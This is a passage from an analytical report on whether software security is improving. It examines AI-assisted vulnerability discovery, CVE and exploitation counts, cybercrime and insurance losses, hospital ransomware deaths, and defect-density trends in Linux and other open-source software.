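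But many of the new entries are serious. Google's researchers found that half of the flaws they identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on the target machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. They think this is largely because people point AI agents at important software. Stenberg argues, in The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, that such bugs tend to be exotic and hard for attackers to use. Garrity's figures fall between these views. Attackers had used 14 of his 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all CVEs.

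### What forecasters expected

FIRST (2026) predicted in February that the number of CVEs published in 2026 would pass 50,000, a first for a single year. Its median forecast was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

FIRST's forecast was accurate until AI-assisted discovery took off. Its median, spread evenly over the year, implies about 19,800 CVEs by the end of April, and the actual total was 2% higher. Gamblin wrote in May that the year was already running 46% ahead of FIRST's forecast, but he used a baseline of 43,757, far below the median that FIRST published.

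In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 CVEs (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)*, 2026). It cited AI-assisted discovery and a 3,119% increase in VulnCheck's output, which amounts to only 811 extra CVEs over four months. The actual total passed 66,000 in September.

At November's pace of about 575 a day, the total would pass the top of FIRST's February interval around 20 December. A good 90% interval should miss about one year in ten, so one miss would not show that the method is unsound. However, the 2025 total was also at the upper edge of FIRST's range, and FIRST then redesigned its model. The February and June forecasts both drew on publication trends, which don't account for a new way of finding bugs.

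### Did attacks rise too?

Known exploitation of vulnerabilities is growing more slowly than the number of published CVEs, which suggests that the rise in CVEs overstates any growth in danger. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which lists those with evidence of use in real attacks. That was 10% more than in the previous six months, while CVEs grew 45%. New KEVs were equal to 1.4% of new CVEs, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

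Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a much steeper rise. It counts 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6.

These results differ partly because the two groups counted different things. VulnCheck includes a flaw of any age when evidence of exploitation first appears, and it accepts evidence from many sources. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were the first to report at least one KEV, led by the WordPress specialist Patchstack. Google seems to have counted only flaws that became public during the period, since its 141 are 0.23% of the year's disclosures. That leaves out older flaws that attackers started using in 2026, so Google's total is much smaller.

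The periods compared also matter. VulnCheck compared the first half of 2026 with the second half of 2025, while Google compared the first eight months of 2026 with all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before a fix existed) in August, against a monthly average of 11 for the eight months. The average from January to July must therefore have been between nine and ten, only slightly above 2025's eight. Google's researchers warned that one attack campaign can distort monthly counts this small.

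Later figures suggest that exploitation has caught up. Clubic reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 known exploited vulnerabilities by November, including 868 in less than five months after June. That is more than twice the monthly pace of the first half of the year. CVE publication accelerated by about the same factor, so the exploited share stayed near 1.4%.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that draws on several KEV lists including VulnCheck's, had 674 new listings for the first eight months of 2026. If its count is comparable to VulnCheck's, about half of VulnCheck's additions that year came after August.

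| Count | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: newly listed flaws of any age | About 450 in the second half | 495 in the first half; 1,363 by November |
| Google: flaws disclosed and exploited | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
| CISA: flaws with confirmed attacks | 245 | 283 by about late October |

All three counts rose, so the reassuring picture from the first half of the year no longer holds. But a KEV's date is the day someone listed it, which can be long after the first attack, so some of the autumn surge may be older activity that VulnCheck and others only recently documented. Security companies also have more sensors on the internet than they used to, so they will catch more attacks.

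### Zero-days and the time to attack

Zero-days are a useful check because their number doesn't depend on how many organisations issue CVEs. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Look What You Made Us Patch* that Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The total stayed between 60 and 100 for five years, while yearly CVEs more than doubled. Detection is imperfect, and Charrier and colleagues suspect that attackers have become better at hiding, so the true number could have grown somewhat.

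The stable period may now be over. An average of 11 zero-days a month comes to about 88 by the end of August 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025. At that rate, 2026 would set a record.

Attackers also use flaws that already have a fix, which security researchers call n-days. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and work out an attack. Google's researchers think most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from n-days, possibly because AI tools make this comparison easier. One group of attackers was using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of it becoming public, and five more groups were using it within a week.

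Garrity found that the median time from a CVE's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. His other figures don't suggest that attackers moved a third faster. The share of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%, and the number they used within 31 days stayed near 200. The drop in the median must therefore have come mainly from vulnerabilities that attackers began using later.

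Growth in the number of published flaws may explain some of the fall in median time to exploitation. Suppose attackers always start using 1% of flaws a month after publication and another 1% after a year. If the number of published flaws is steady, the two groups are the same size. If publication doubles over the year, newly exploited flaws that are a month old outnumber year-old ones by two to one, and the median time to exploitation drops to one month, even though attackers haven't started using any individual flaw sooner.

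VulnCheck has measured even shorter times since the summer, including an attempt to attack a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in NIST's database. Most organisations can't install a fix that quickly. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* summarises Microsoft data that put the median time to fix a flaw at about two weeks for Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers, while network devices can stay unfixed for over a year. Attackers who take 80 days can therefore still find many unfixed systems.

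### Discovery effort and harm

The CVE total mainly measures how hard people look for flaws and how thoroughly they record them. It rose when MITRE cleared its backlog, when the Linux developers changed their CVE policy, when GitHub assigned CVE numbers to its old warnings and when AI tools made searching easier. None of these events made existing software worse. The total also doesn't measure how many flaws remain, which depends on how buggy software is and how much of it there is.

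The number of published flaws is also a poor guide to harm, because attackers concentrate on a few of them. Microsoft estimates that attackers have used only about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws in the catalogue since 1999. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that VulnCheck recorded 99,000 attempts to steal passwords and access keys from its decoy servers in October 2026, and that 68,000 of them used the same flaw in Next.js, a tool for building websites.

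Severity scores don't solve this problem. Medium-severity flaws made up 6% of those that attackers used for this kind of theft, but 23% of the attempts. Many of them let an attacker read a file without running code, which gets a lower score but is enough to steal a password.

Finding a flaw can reduce harm, because a company can fix it before attackers discover it, but only people who install the fix benefit. For people on unsupported machines, publishing a flaw mostly helps attackers. In India, about 41% of web traffic from Windows desktops in September 2026 came from Windows 10, whose users now get security fixes only if they enrol in a special programme.

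The rise in exploited vulnerabilities since the summer is a worse sign than the rise in CVEs, because exploited vulnerabilities are closer to harm. But a KEV count weights a flaw in an obscure plugin the same as one that lets criminals into thousands of hospitals. It also misses harm that doesn't involve a successful attack. In October 2026, for example, researchers disclosed weaknesses in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Some operators, including governments in Europe, took their own sites offline because they feared hackers would attack before they could install the fix.

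## Have losses from cybercrime and data breaches grown?

Financial losses are a closer measure of harm than counts of software flaws, and the two most cited records of them have risen steeply. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024 and about $1.1 billion in 2015. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) estimates that an organisation's yearly chance of a security incident almost quadrupled between 2008 and 2024. Neither record directly measures harm from faulty software, and insurers, who pay for many of these incidents, report more mixed trends.

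### What the FBI's total contains

IC3 collects complaints through a website, and each complaint gets a single crime type. Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 losses, or 85%. Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, mostly in cryptocurrency. These scams often begin with a text message or a contact on a dating app. The criminals then send the victim to a fake trading site that shows invented profits, and the victim discovers the fraud when trying to withdraw the money. The victim's phone, bank and web browser may work correctly throughout.

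The FBI's "cyber threat" categories more closely reflect harm from broken software. They are breaches of organisations' systems, ransomware (malicious software that blocks access to a computer until the victim pays), other malware, botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and SIM swaps, in which a criminal tricks a phone company into transferring the victim's number.

| Losses reported to IC3 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
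|---|---|---|---|
| All crime types | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Investment fraud | $4.6 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | $2.9 billion | $2.8 billion | $3.0 billion |
| The five cyber threat categories combined | $666 million | $414 million | $518 million |

The five cyber threat categories made up 2.5% of losses reported to the FBI in 2025, down from 5.3% in 2023. Their combined losses fell 22% over those two years while the total rose by two-thirds, so the growth came from other categories. Three years of such volatile figures can't establish a trend. Reported ransomware losses, for example, went from $60 million to $12 million and then to $32 million.

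The true share of losses caused by broken software could be lower than 2.5%, because SIM swaps exploit phone company staff and many breaches begin with a stolen password. It could also be higher. The FBI has a separate category for leaks of individuals' personal data, which cost $1.3 billion in 2025, and some of those leaks must come from software flaws. Business email compromise, in which criminals trick a company into paying the wrong account, also sometimes starts with a break-in. Adding all the personal data leaks would still bring the share to less than 9%.

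The FBI's figures also leave out most of the damage from ransomware. The 3,611 victims who complained in 2025 reported losses averaging about $9,000, or $32 million in total. These losses usually exclude lost business, staff time, equipment and outside repair work, and some victims give no figure at all. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that the insurance broker Willis put the average ransomware loss at $5.3 million. If every victim had lost that much, the total would be about $19 billion, nearly as much as the FBI recorded for all kinds of crime combined. That is surely too high, since Willis's clients are presumably much larger than the typical complainant, but $32 million is far too low.

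The growth in fraud is probably real. Between 2015 and 2025, complaints rose 3.5-fold and losses about nineteenfold, so the average loss per complaint rose from under $4,000 to $20,699. Greater awareness of IC3 could explain the additional complaints, but it is less likely to explain such a large increase in the average loss.

The FBI also labels complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 of these in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The label applies whether or not AI caused the loss, and it misses victims who never realised that a voice or video was fake.

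### Incidents on the public record

Cyentia counted about 450 security incidents per quarter in 2008 and about 3,000 in 2024. It estimated that a typical firm's chance of having at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5% to 9.3%, and that the median loss rose from $190,000 to $2.9 million after adjusting for inflation.

The data come mainly from Zywave, a company that compiles incident records for insurers. Its database holds more than 150,000 incidents taken from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom of information requests. An incident enters the database only when it becomes public, so each new disclosure rule adds incidents that companies would once have kept quiet. In 2003 California became the first US state to require companies to tell people when their data was breached, and the last two states followed in 2018. Since December 2023, companies listed in the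 United States have also had to disclose serious incidents to investors. Cyentia says that disclosure laws helped drive the rise in the early years.

The yearly probability has a similar weakness. Nobody knows how many organisations exist worldwide, so Cyentia divided by the number of organisations in its own incident database, which leaves out every firm that has never had a public incident. The 9.3% is therefore too high for an average firm, as Cyentia acknowledges, and its growth since 2008 partly reflects growth in reporting.

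The rise in the median loss is harder to dismiss. Disclosure laws should push the median down by bringing small incidents to light. The median did fall for incidents caused by accidental disclosure or by insiders, from $150,000 to about $7,000. The overall median still rose, probably mainly because of ransomware, whose median loss increased twentyfold to $3.2 million.

However, it is unclear how much the overall median rose. The $2.9 million figure is the end point of a trend estimate. Elsewhere in the study, the median for 2024 incidents is $950,000, which would make the increase fivefold instead of fifteenfold. Cyentia also examined 2024 incidents found by Feedly, a service that monitors news and other online sources. Their median was $28.5 million, because the media mostly cover large incidents. Most incidents in Cyentia's main database have no loss figure, so its median describes only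 those whose costs became public.

Other Cyentia results show declines among larger companies. The yearly chance of an incident fell for companies with more than $100 billion in revenue, by half according to the study's summary and by a third according to its detailed analysis. Only a few dozen companies are that large, so neither estimate is very reliable. But the number of incidents relative to the number of firms fell in every size group above $100 million in revenue and rose in both groups below it.

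Losses also fell in some categories. The 90th-percentile loss from system intrusions dropped from $221 million to $7.4 million, and the median loss in retail dropped from $6.5 million to $142,000. Cyentia suspects that card-industry security rules and chip cards limited how much data criminals could steal from shops. If so, the retail industry learned from its losses.

Attackers have nevertheless come to exploit software flaws more often. Among incidents whose method Cyentia could identify, the share involving attacks on web applications and other internet-facing programs rose from about 5% in 2016 to 34% in 2024. Stolen or misused accounts were still the most common method, at 46%.

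### What insurers pay

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because insurers check the losses and know how many customers they have. Insurers can therefore separate frequency, the number of claims per policy, from severity, the average cost of a claim.

Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) reported that claim severity fell by more than half in the first half of 2025 and that claims above €1 million became about 30% less frequent, while the total number of claims stayed level. Allianz attributes the improvement to large companies' spending on security, detection and response. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 policyholders, gives a similar result for 2025. According to Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026), Coalition's claim frequency rose 3% while severity fell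 19%, so claims cost per policy fell about 17% (1.03 × 0.81 ≈ 0.83). Ransomware gangs raised their initial demands by 47%, but 86% of the companies they attacked refused to pay.

At the insurer Chubb, by contrast, claims from companies with at least $1 billion in revenue became 68% less frequent between 2020 and 2025, but the average cost of a claim roughly doubled in the last of those years. That average would have had to about triple over the five years to keep the cost per policy level. For mid-sized companies, frequency reached a five-year low of 1.51 claims per 100 policies, while the average cost of a claim rose 210% to about $319,000. The cost per policy therefore fell only if frequency had started above roughly 4.7 claims per 100 policies.

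The largest set of claims shows rising losses. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) analysed 69,683 pooled US insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. The median loss rose 80% from 2019 to 2024, from about $60,000 to $110,000. Consumer prices rose 23% over the same period, so the real increase was about 46%. The threshold for the most expensive 2.5% of claims rose from $2.4 million to $5.1 million.

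| Source | Period | Claims per policy | Cost of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz Commercial | First half of 2025 | Total number of claims level | Down more than 50% |
| Coalition | 2024 to 2025 | Up 3% | Down 19% |
| Chubb, large companies | 2020 to 2025 | Down 68% | Up about 100% in 2025 alone |
| Chubb, mid-sized companies | Five years to 2025 | Lowest in five years | Up 210% |
| Verizon | 2019 to 2024 | Not measured | Median up 80% |

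Verizon left out claims on which insurers paid nothing, including those for incidents that cost less than the policy's deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays). If insurers raised deductibles during those years, the data would have excluded more small incidents, and the median would have risen even if no incident had become more expensive. Verizon's 2024 figures may also change, because lawsuits can add to a claim for years. Verizon regards its loss figures as a minimum.

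These insurers' customers don't represent everyone. Many policies require customers to take security measures, and companies that can't meet the requirements may go without cover. Allianz reports that in Germany insured companies' losses rose about 70% over four years, while total economic damage from cybercrime rose 250%. Insured companies may have done better partly because insurers selected careful ones.

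Insurance claims also give a rough idea of how much damage comes from software flaws. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, another cyber insurer, attributes 7.0% of this year's losses to known vulnerabilities, down from 25% in the second half of 2024, though they were still the largest technical cause. One insurer's losses over a few months can depend on a few large claims, so the drop may not last. The drop is also hard to reconcile with the rising number of exploited vulnerabilities, unless companies now contain attacks sooner.

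### Are data breaches becoming larger or more frequent?

In *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest tested for a trend in US data breaches from 2005 to 2015, using a list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation. They measured each breach by the number of personal records exposed and analysed attacks separately from carelessness, such as losing a laptop.

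Breach sizes fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The number of breaches per day fitted a negative binomial distribution, which allows daily counts to vary more than they would if breaches occurred independently at a constant rate. Edwards and colleagues then fitted versions of these distributions that could change over time, and found no increase in either the size or the frequency of breaches.

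This conflicted with the impression given by news coverage of several enormous breaches in the last few years of the period. But even an unchanging log-normal distribution with a wide spread will occasionally produce a record-breaking event, and two or three close together can easily look like a trend.

The result may not hold for later years. Cyentia's count of incidents also levelled off from 2013, then began climbing again around 2019 as ransomware spread. In *Modeling and Predicting Cyber Hacking Breaches* (2018), Maochao Xu and colleagues extended the period to 2017 and found that hacking breaches, the only kind they studied, had become more frequent but not larger. The number of records exposed is also a poor measure of harm from ransomware, which can shut down a factory for weeks without leaking any data.

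### Why surveys of losses mislead

Many of the largest estimates of cybercrime losses come from surveys, which ask a sample of people or companies what they lost and scale up the answers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, explains why this method works badly for losses.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, and one claims to have lost $50,000 while the rest report no losses. The average loss is $50 per person, which becomes $10 billion when scaled up to 200 million adults, all from one unverified answer. A single wrong answer barely changes the result of a voting survey because each person has only one vote.

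The errors also mostly inflate the total. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so a large exaggeration has no equally large understatement to cancel it. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey on identity theft, two respondents gave answers that would have added $37 billion to the national estimate, more than everyone else's losses combined. The commission excluded those answers, but an exaggeration a tenth as large might have gone unnoticed.

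Florêncio and Herley's criticism applies less to the FBI's total, which adds up complaints without scaling them to the population, and hardly at all to insurance claims. It applies more to the annual study that the Ponemon Institute carries out for IBM. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than a year earlier. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says the sample was 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Ponemon interviews staff at organisations it recruits, so the sample isn't random.

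IBM's average is about 60 times the median of $83,000 in Verizon's claims. Both could be accurate, because an average in heavy-tailed data depends mostly on the expensive cases, and IBM's sample probably contains larger breaches. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), only 0.7% of claims from companies with less than $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 24% of claims from larger companies. A survey that recruited a few more large companies each year would therefore report rising costs even if costs had not changed for companies of any given size. IBM's average was $4 million in 2016 and has risen by about a quarter in ten years, which is less than inflation.

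### The cost studies of 2012 and 2019

The British government published an estimate in 2011 that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, and many researchers doubted it. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, and seven colleagues responded with *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). For each type of crime, they looked for the best available data, such as banks' fraud figures, police records and studies of what criminals earned. Where they had figures only for Britain, they estimated the global figures from Britain's share of world GDP, about 5%.

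"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" separates criminals' earnings and victims' direct losses from indirect losses, such as those caused by customers giving up online banking, and from the cost of defence. It gives no combined total, because people would quote it without the caveats.

The study also grouped crimes by how much they depended on computers. Traditional frauds that people now commit online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost a typical citizen a few hundred pounds, euros or dollars a year. Frauds that the internet had changed, such as payment card fraud, cost a few pounds, euros or dollars. Crimes that could not exist without computers cost only tens of pence or cents, but defending against them cost perhaps ten times what criminals earned from them. For example, one botnet sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while spending on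 spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

Anderson and a slightly different group repeated the study in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). They found that about half of all property crime now happened online and that many patterns were fairly stable. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value in the seven years between the two studies, but had fallen slightly as a share of spending.

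That is the best evidence of a learning curve in this area, and payment fraud can be measured as a share of all payments. Banks also reimburse many victims, which gives them a reason to reduce fraud and records of whether they succeeded. However, the study ended before ransomware's most expensive years, so its finding that purely computer-based crime was stable may be out of date.

### Losses per dollar of online commerce

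One way to apply Jardine's idea of dividing cybercrime by the size of the internet is to divide the losses reported by the FBI by online retail sales. The US Census Bureau estimates those sales at roughly $1.12 trillion for 2023, $1.19 trillion for 2024 and $1.23 trillion for 2025. These figures give the following ratios.

| Reported losses per $1,000 of US online retail sales | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
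|---|---|---|---|
| All crime types | $11 | $14 | $17 |
| The five cyber threat categories combined | $0.60 | $0.35 | $0.42 |

Losses rose much faster than online shopping, and the gap is even wider over a decade. In 2015 Americans spent about $340 billion online and reported $1.1 billion in losses, or about $3 per $1,000 spent. That rate has since risen more than fivefold. Total losses grew by about 34% a year over the decade, and few measures of the internet's size have grown that fast. Jardine's 2015 study used figures from before this surge, and its conclusion that cyberspace was safer than people thought no longer seems right for fraud.

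Losses in the categories most closely related to broken software fell by about 30% relative to online sales in two years. But these categories cover only part of the harm, because the FBI records little of what ransomware costs.

Online retail is also a questionable denominator for most of these losses. Someone can send their savings to a fake cryptocurrency exchange without ever having bought anything online. Population would be a better denominator for investment fraud, and the US population has grown so slowly that losses per person rose almost as fast as total losses.

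A more basic objection to Jardine is that victims bear the total losses, however much online activity grows. A retired couple who lose their house don't lose less because online shopping increased that year, and the police must investigate every additional case whatever the rate. For a safety learning curve, though, the ratio of losses to online activity is still the relevant measure.

### Deaths linked to hospital ransomware

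Ransomware has also killed people. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health researchers at the University of Minnesota, estimated how many in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023). They compiled a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 and matched it to records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They then compared changes at the attacked hospitals with changes at similar hospitals that were not attacked.

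To study how attacks affect death rates, McGlave and colleagues looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, since the attack couldn't have influenced who they were. Comparing death rates for all patients before and after an attack would mislead, because the patients who come in during an attack may be sicker or healthier than usual, which would change the death rate even if the quality of care stayed the same. Hospitals under attack often send ambulances elsewhere and cancel planned operations, and the number of patients fell by about a fifth in the first week.

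Normally about 3 in 100 Medicare patients die during a hospital stay, but about 4 in 100 died among those already in hospital when an attack began. Doctors and nurses lost access to test results, medication records and monitoring systems. The researchers estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

The lower figure exceeds the roughly 30 deaths that MacKenzie attributed to software errors worldwide up to 1992. It is likely an undercount, because it leaves out younger patients with other insurance and anyone whose ambulance had to travel further. The estimate is uncertain because the number of deaths is small, and it covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether hospitals became better at coping. Attacks became more common, though. In a separate 2022 study, Neprash and colleagues counted 43 ransomware attacks on American health care providers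 in 2016 and 91 in 2021.

Individual deaths are much harder to attribute. In 2020 a woman in Germany died after an attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city. Prosecutors opened a homicide investigation but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death during a 2024 attack on the company that ran its blood tests. The wait was one of several factors, so a register that listed a single cause for each death could easily have left out the attack.

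## Is code less buggy, or is there only more of it?

The number of published flaws rises when there is more software to search, even if programmers make mistakes no more often than before. Engineers adjust for this by measuring defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines of code. The total number of defects can rise while the rate falls, as can happen with aviation accidents. Defect density is the closest software equivalent of an accident rate, but it divides by the amount of code, not by how much people use it.

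### Three ways to count defects

Static analysis tools search a program's code for known kinds of mistake without running it. For example, a tool might look for code that never releases a lock it has taken to keep other parts of the program from interfering. Researchers can run the same tool on every past version of a program, so they can count faults the same way across decades. But a tool finds only the patterns its developers thought of, and many of its reports are wrong. In *Faults in Linux 2.6*, Palix and colleagues (2014) checked 5,169 reports on the Linux kernel by hand and judged that 3,146 of them, or 61%, were real faults. Static analysis also can't detect a bad requirement, such as the one behind the 737 MAX crashes, because the code does what its designers asked.

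Test findings are the defects a team discovers before release. A team that finds fifty bugs may have written worse code than a team that finds ten, or it may have tested more thoroughly. Field reports, which come from users after release, are closest to what people experience, but they depend on how many people use the program and how many of them report problems. A popular program can therefore look worse than an obscure one of the same quality.

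Error rates also depend on which code is counted in the denominator. The Shape of Code's *defect density* reproduces figures from a 1984 study in which Victor Basili and Barry Perricone analysed a Fortran program of 90,000 lines. Its smallest modules, of up to 50 lines, had 16 errors per thousand lines. Among only those small modules that contained an error, the rate was 65. Both figures are correct, but comparing the first for one program with the second for another would make two equally buggy programs appear to differ fourfold.

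Palix and colleagues found fewer than 0.09 faults per thousand lines in the 2011 Linux kernel, less than a hundredth of the Fortran program's lower figure. The two figures are not comparable, because the Fortran study counted many kinds of error, while the Linux study counted only about a dozen kinds that a tool could recognise. Fault rates show a meaningful trend only when they are measured in the same way on the same body of code.

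### Fewer faults per line in Linux

Linux has the best long record of this sort. Andy Chou and colleagues studied its early versions in 2001, and Palix and colleagues later built similar checks for versions released from the end of 2003 to July 2011.

| Linux versions | Code | Faults found | Faults per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.4.1 | More than 17 times larger | More than 33 times as many | Roughly doubled |
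| 2.6.0 to 3.0 | 2.6 times larger | Up 12.5% | Down 57% |

Between 2003 and 2011, the kernel's faults barely increased while its code more than doubled. Programmers introduced faults at a growing rate, but in many versions they removed more than they added. A new file system, btrfs, brought 31 faults of a single kind into the kernel. An older one, cifs, had 52 faults in one version, 16 in the next and two by 2011.

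The improvement may not extend to other kinds of bug. Coccinelle, the tool behind the study, is free, and Pathak (2018), in *Faults in Linux 3.x*, notes that kernel developers regularly submitted fixes for faults that Coccinelle and similar tools had found. The developers were removing the same kinds of mistakes that the researchers counted. That is a real improvement, but it is weaker evidence of a decline in subtler errors that no tool looks for.

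Pathak ran the same kind of analysis on the versions from 3.0 to 3.19, which came out in February 2015. She found 567 new bugs, and six types of fault became less common between 2012 and 2015. However, 409 of the 567 were of one type, where code uses a pointer (a reference to a place in memory) before checking that it is valid. This isn't always an error, because the check is sometimes unnecessary. She gives no overall figure for bugs per line of code, so it isn't clear whether the density kept falling.

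GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) seems to contradict the Linux result. GitHub ran its static analysis tool, CodeQL, on every change made to several thousand popular open-source projects over five years. A line written in 2020 was just as likely to introduce a potential vulnerability as one written in 2016. GitHub didn't check CodeQL's alerts by hand and calls them only a proxy for vulnerabilities. A tool built in 2020 may also recognise mistakes in recent programming styles better than in older ones, which would make recent code look worse.

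But both results can be right, because GitHub measured the mistakes entering the code and Palix and colleagues measured the mistakes still in it. In a steady state, the number of flaws present equals the number added each year times the average number of years each one survives. If a project adds 100 flaws a year and each lasts four years, about 400 are present at any time. If reviewers start finding and fixing them in two years, that falls to 200, even though programmers still add 100 a year.

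Linux's reviewers may have improved in this way for most faults but not all. The median lifespan of a fault fell from 1.56 years for those introduced in the earlier versions of the period to 1.00 year for those introduced in the later versions. The average lifespan rose slightly, from 2.41 to 2.60 years, so a minority of faults must have survived longer.

### Debian and Red Hat

Studies of published vulnerabilities are less encouraging. Debian is a free operating system built from tens of thousands of separately written packages, which makes it a broad sample of open-source software. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities in Debian from 2001 to 2016. The yearly total rose, as expected, since Debian grew from 8,500 packages in 2002 to 52,000 in 2017. But the number of vulnerabilities per affected package also rose.

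They took this as evidence that growth alone doesn't explain the total. It is only partial evidence, because their average covers only packages with at least one reported vulnerability that year, just as the Fortran figure covers only modules with errors. A package that goes from one vulnerability to none drops out, which can raise the average. Packages also grow, and the study doesn't divide by lines of code. Vulnerabilities were heavily concentrated, with the Linux kernel alone accounting for 12%, so the average depends a good deal on a few large programs that many researchers examine.

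Red Hat, a company that sells Linux-based software to businesses, has a longer record. Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari (2025), in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components*, counted how many of its products and components received security fixes each year from 1999 to 2024. Both counts trended upward. The product count levelled off from about 2016, at a median of 542 a year, and was 466 in 2024. The researchers saw no levelling for components, though the 2024 count of 5,847 was only 2% above the median since 2016.

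The levelling off is a weak sign of improvement. A product with one fix counts the same as a product with fifty, so the count can't rise much once nearly every product needs a fix each year. The study also doesn't adjust for how many products Red Hat offers, as Ruohonen and colleagues acknowledge, so the share needing fixes may have fallen if the range grew or risen if it shrank.

The kinds of flaw that researchers publish have hardly changed either. *A Historical and Statistical Study of the Software Vulnerability Landscape* (Gueye and Mell, 2021) examined the severity ratings of about 118,000 vulnerabilities published from 2005 to 2019. In nearly every year, most could be exploited over a network, without much difficulty or a login. Gueye and Mell concluded that the software industry had not done well at correcting its most common mistakes. Their data cover the mix of vulnerabilities but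 not the amount of code, so they can't show whether those mistakes became rarer per line.

### How quickly code grows

In *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software* (2017), Les Hatton, Diomidis Spinellis and Michiel van Genuchten analysed more than 404 million lines of code from open-source and commercial systems and found that a system's code doubles about every 42 months.

At that pace, doubling every 3.5 years, code grows about 7.2-fold in a decade. If defect density halves meanwhile, the number of defects still grows about 3.6-fold. To keep the number constant, density would have to fall by 86% in a decade. Linux's defect density fell between 2003 and 2011 at a rate equivalent to about 67% a decade. A system that improved at that rate but grew at the typical pace would have 2.4 times as many defects after ten years.

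Linux's fault count stayed nearly flat because its code grew more slowly than that, doubling about every five and a half years. Debian's package count doubled at a similar pace. If code doubles every five and a half years and defect density halves in ten, defects grow only about 1.8-fold in a decade. The result is quite sensitive to the growth rate, so 3.6 is an illustration, not a measurement of all software.

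More defects don't necessarily mean more harm, because much of the added code provides features that few people use, and a larger program may do the work of several older ones. The extra code still helps attackers, since one flaw in a rarely used feature can be enough to break in if that feature is switched on.

Borrowed code makes programs larger. GitHub estimated that 80% or more of the code in most applications comes from packages that other people wrote. JavaScript projects relied directly on a median of ten packages, and on a median of 683 once the packages those relied on were included. Even a careful programmer may therefore ship a lot of poorly written code from other people.

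### Do a program's vulnerabilities run out?

Fixing a vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it contains few others, but makes little difference if it contains a great many, because attackers can find another. Geer called these cases "sparse" and "dense". If vulnerabilities are sparse, a program that stopped changing would eventually become secure. Standard theories of reliability growth assume that the number of vulnerabilities is limited and falls with each repair.

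According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued in the mid-2000s that there was no clear evidence that finding vulnerabilities made software more secure. If finding flaws doesn't reduce the rate of later discoveries, publishing flaws may do more harm than good, because attackers can use them against people who haven't installed the fix.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), however, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found evidence that code can become less buggy with age. They studied 7.5 years and 15 releases of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security, and separated the vulnerabilities present at the start from those added later. Reports of the original vulnerabilities showed a statistically significant decline. But the decline was slow, since the median lifetime of those vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years, and the developers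 kept adding new code with new flaws.

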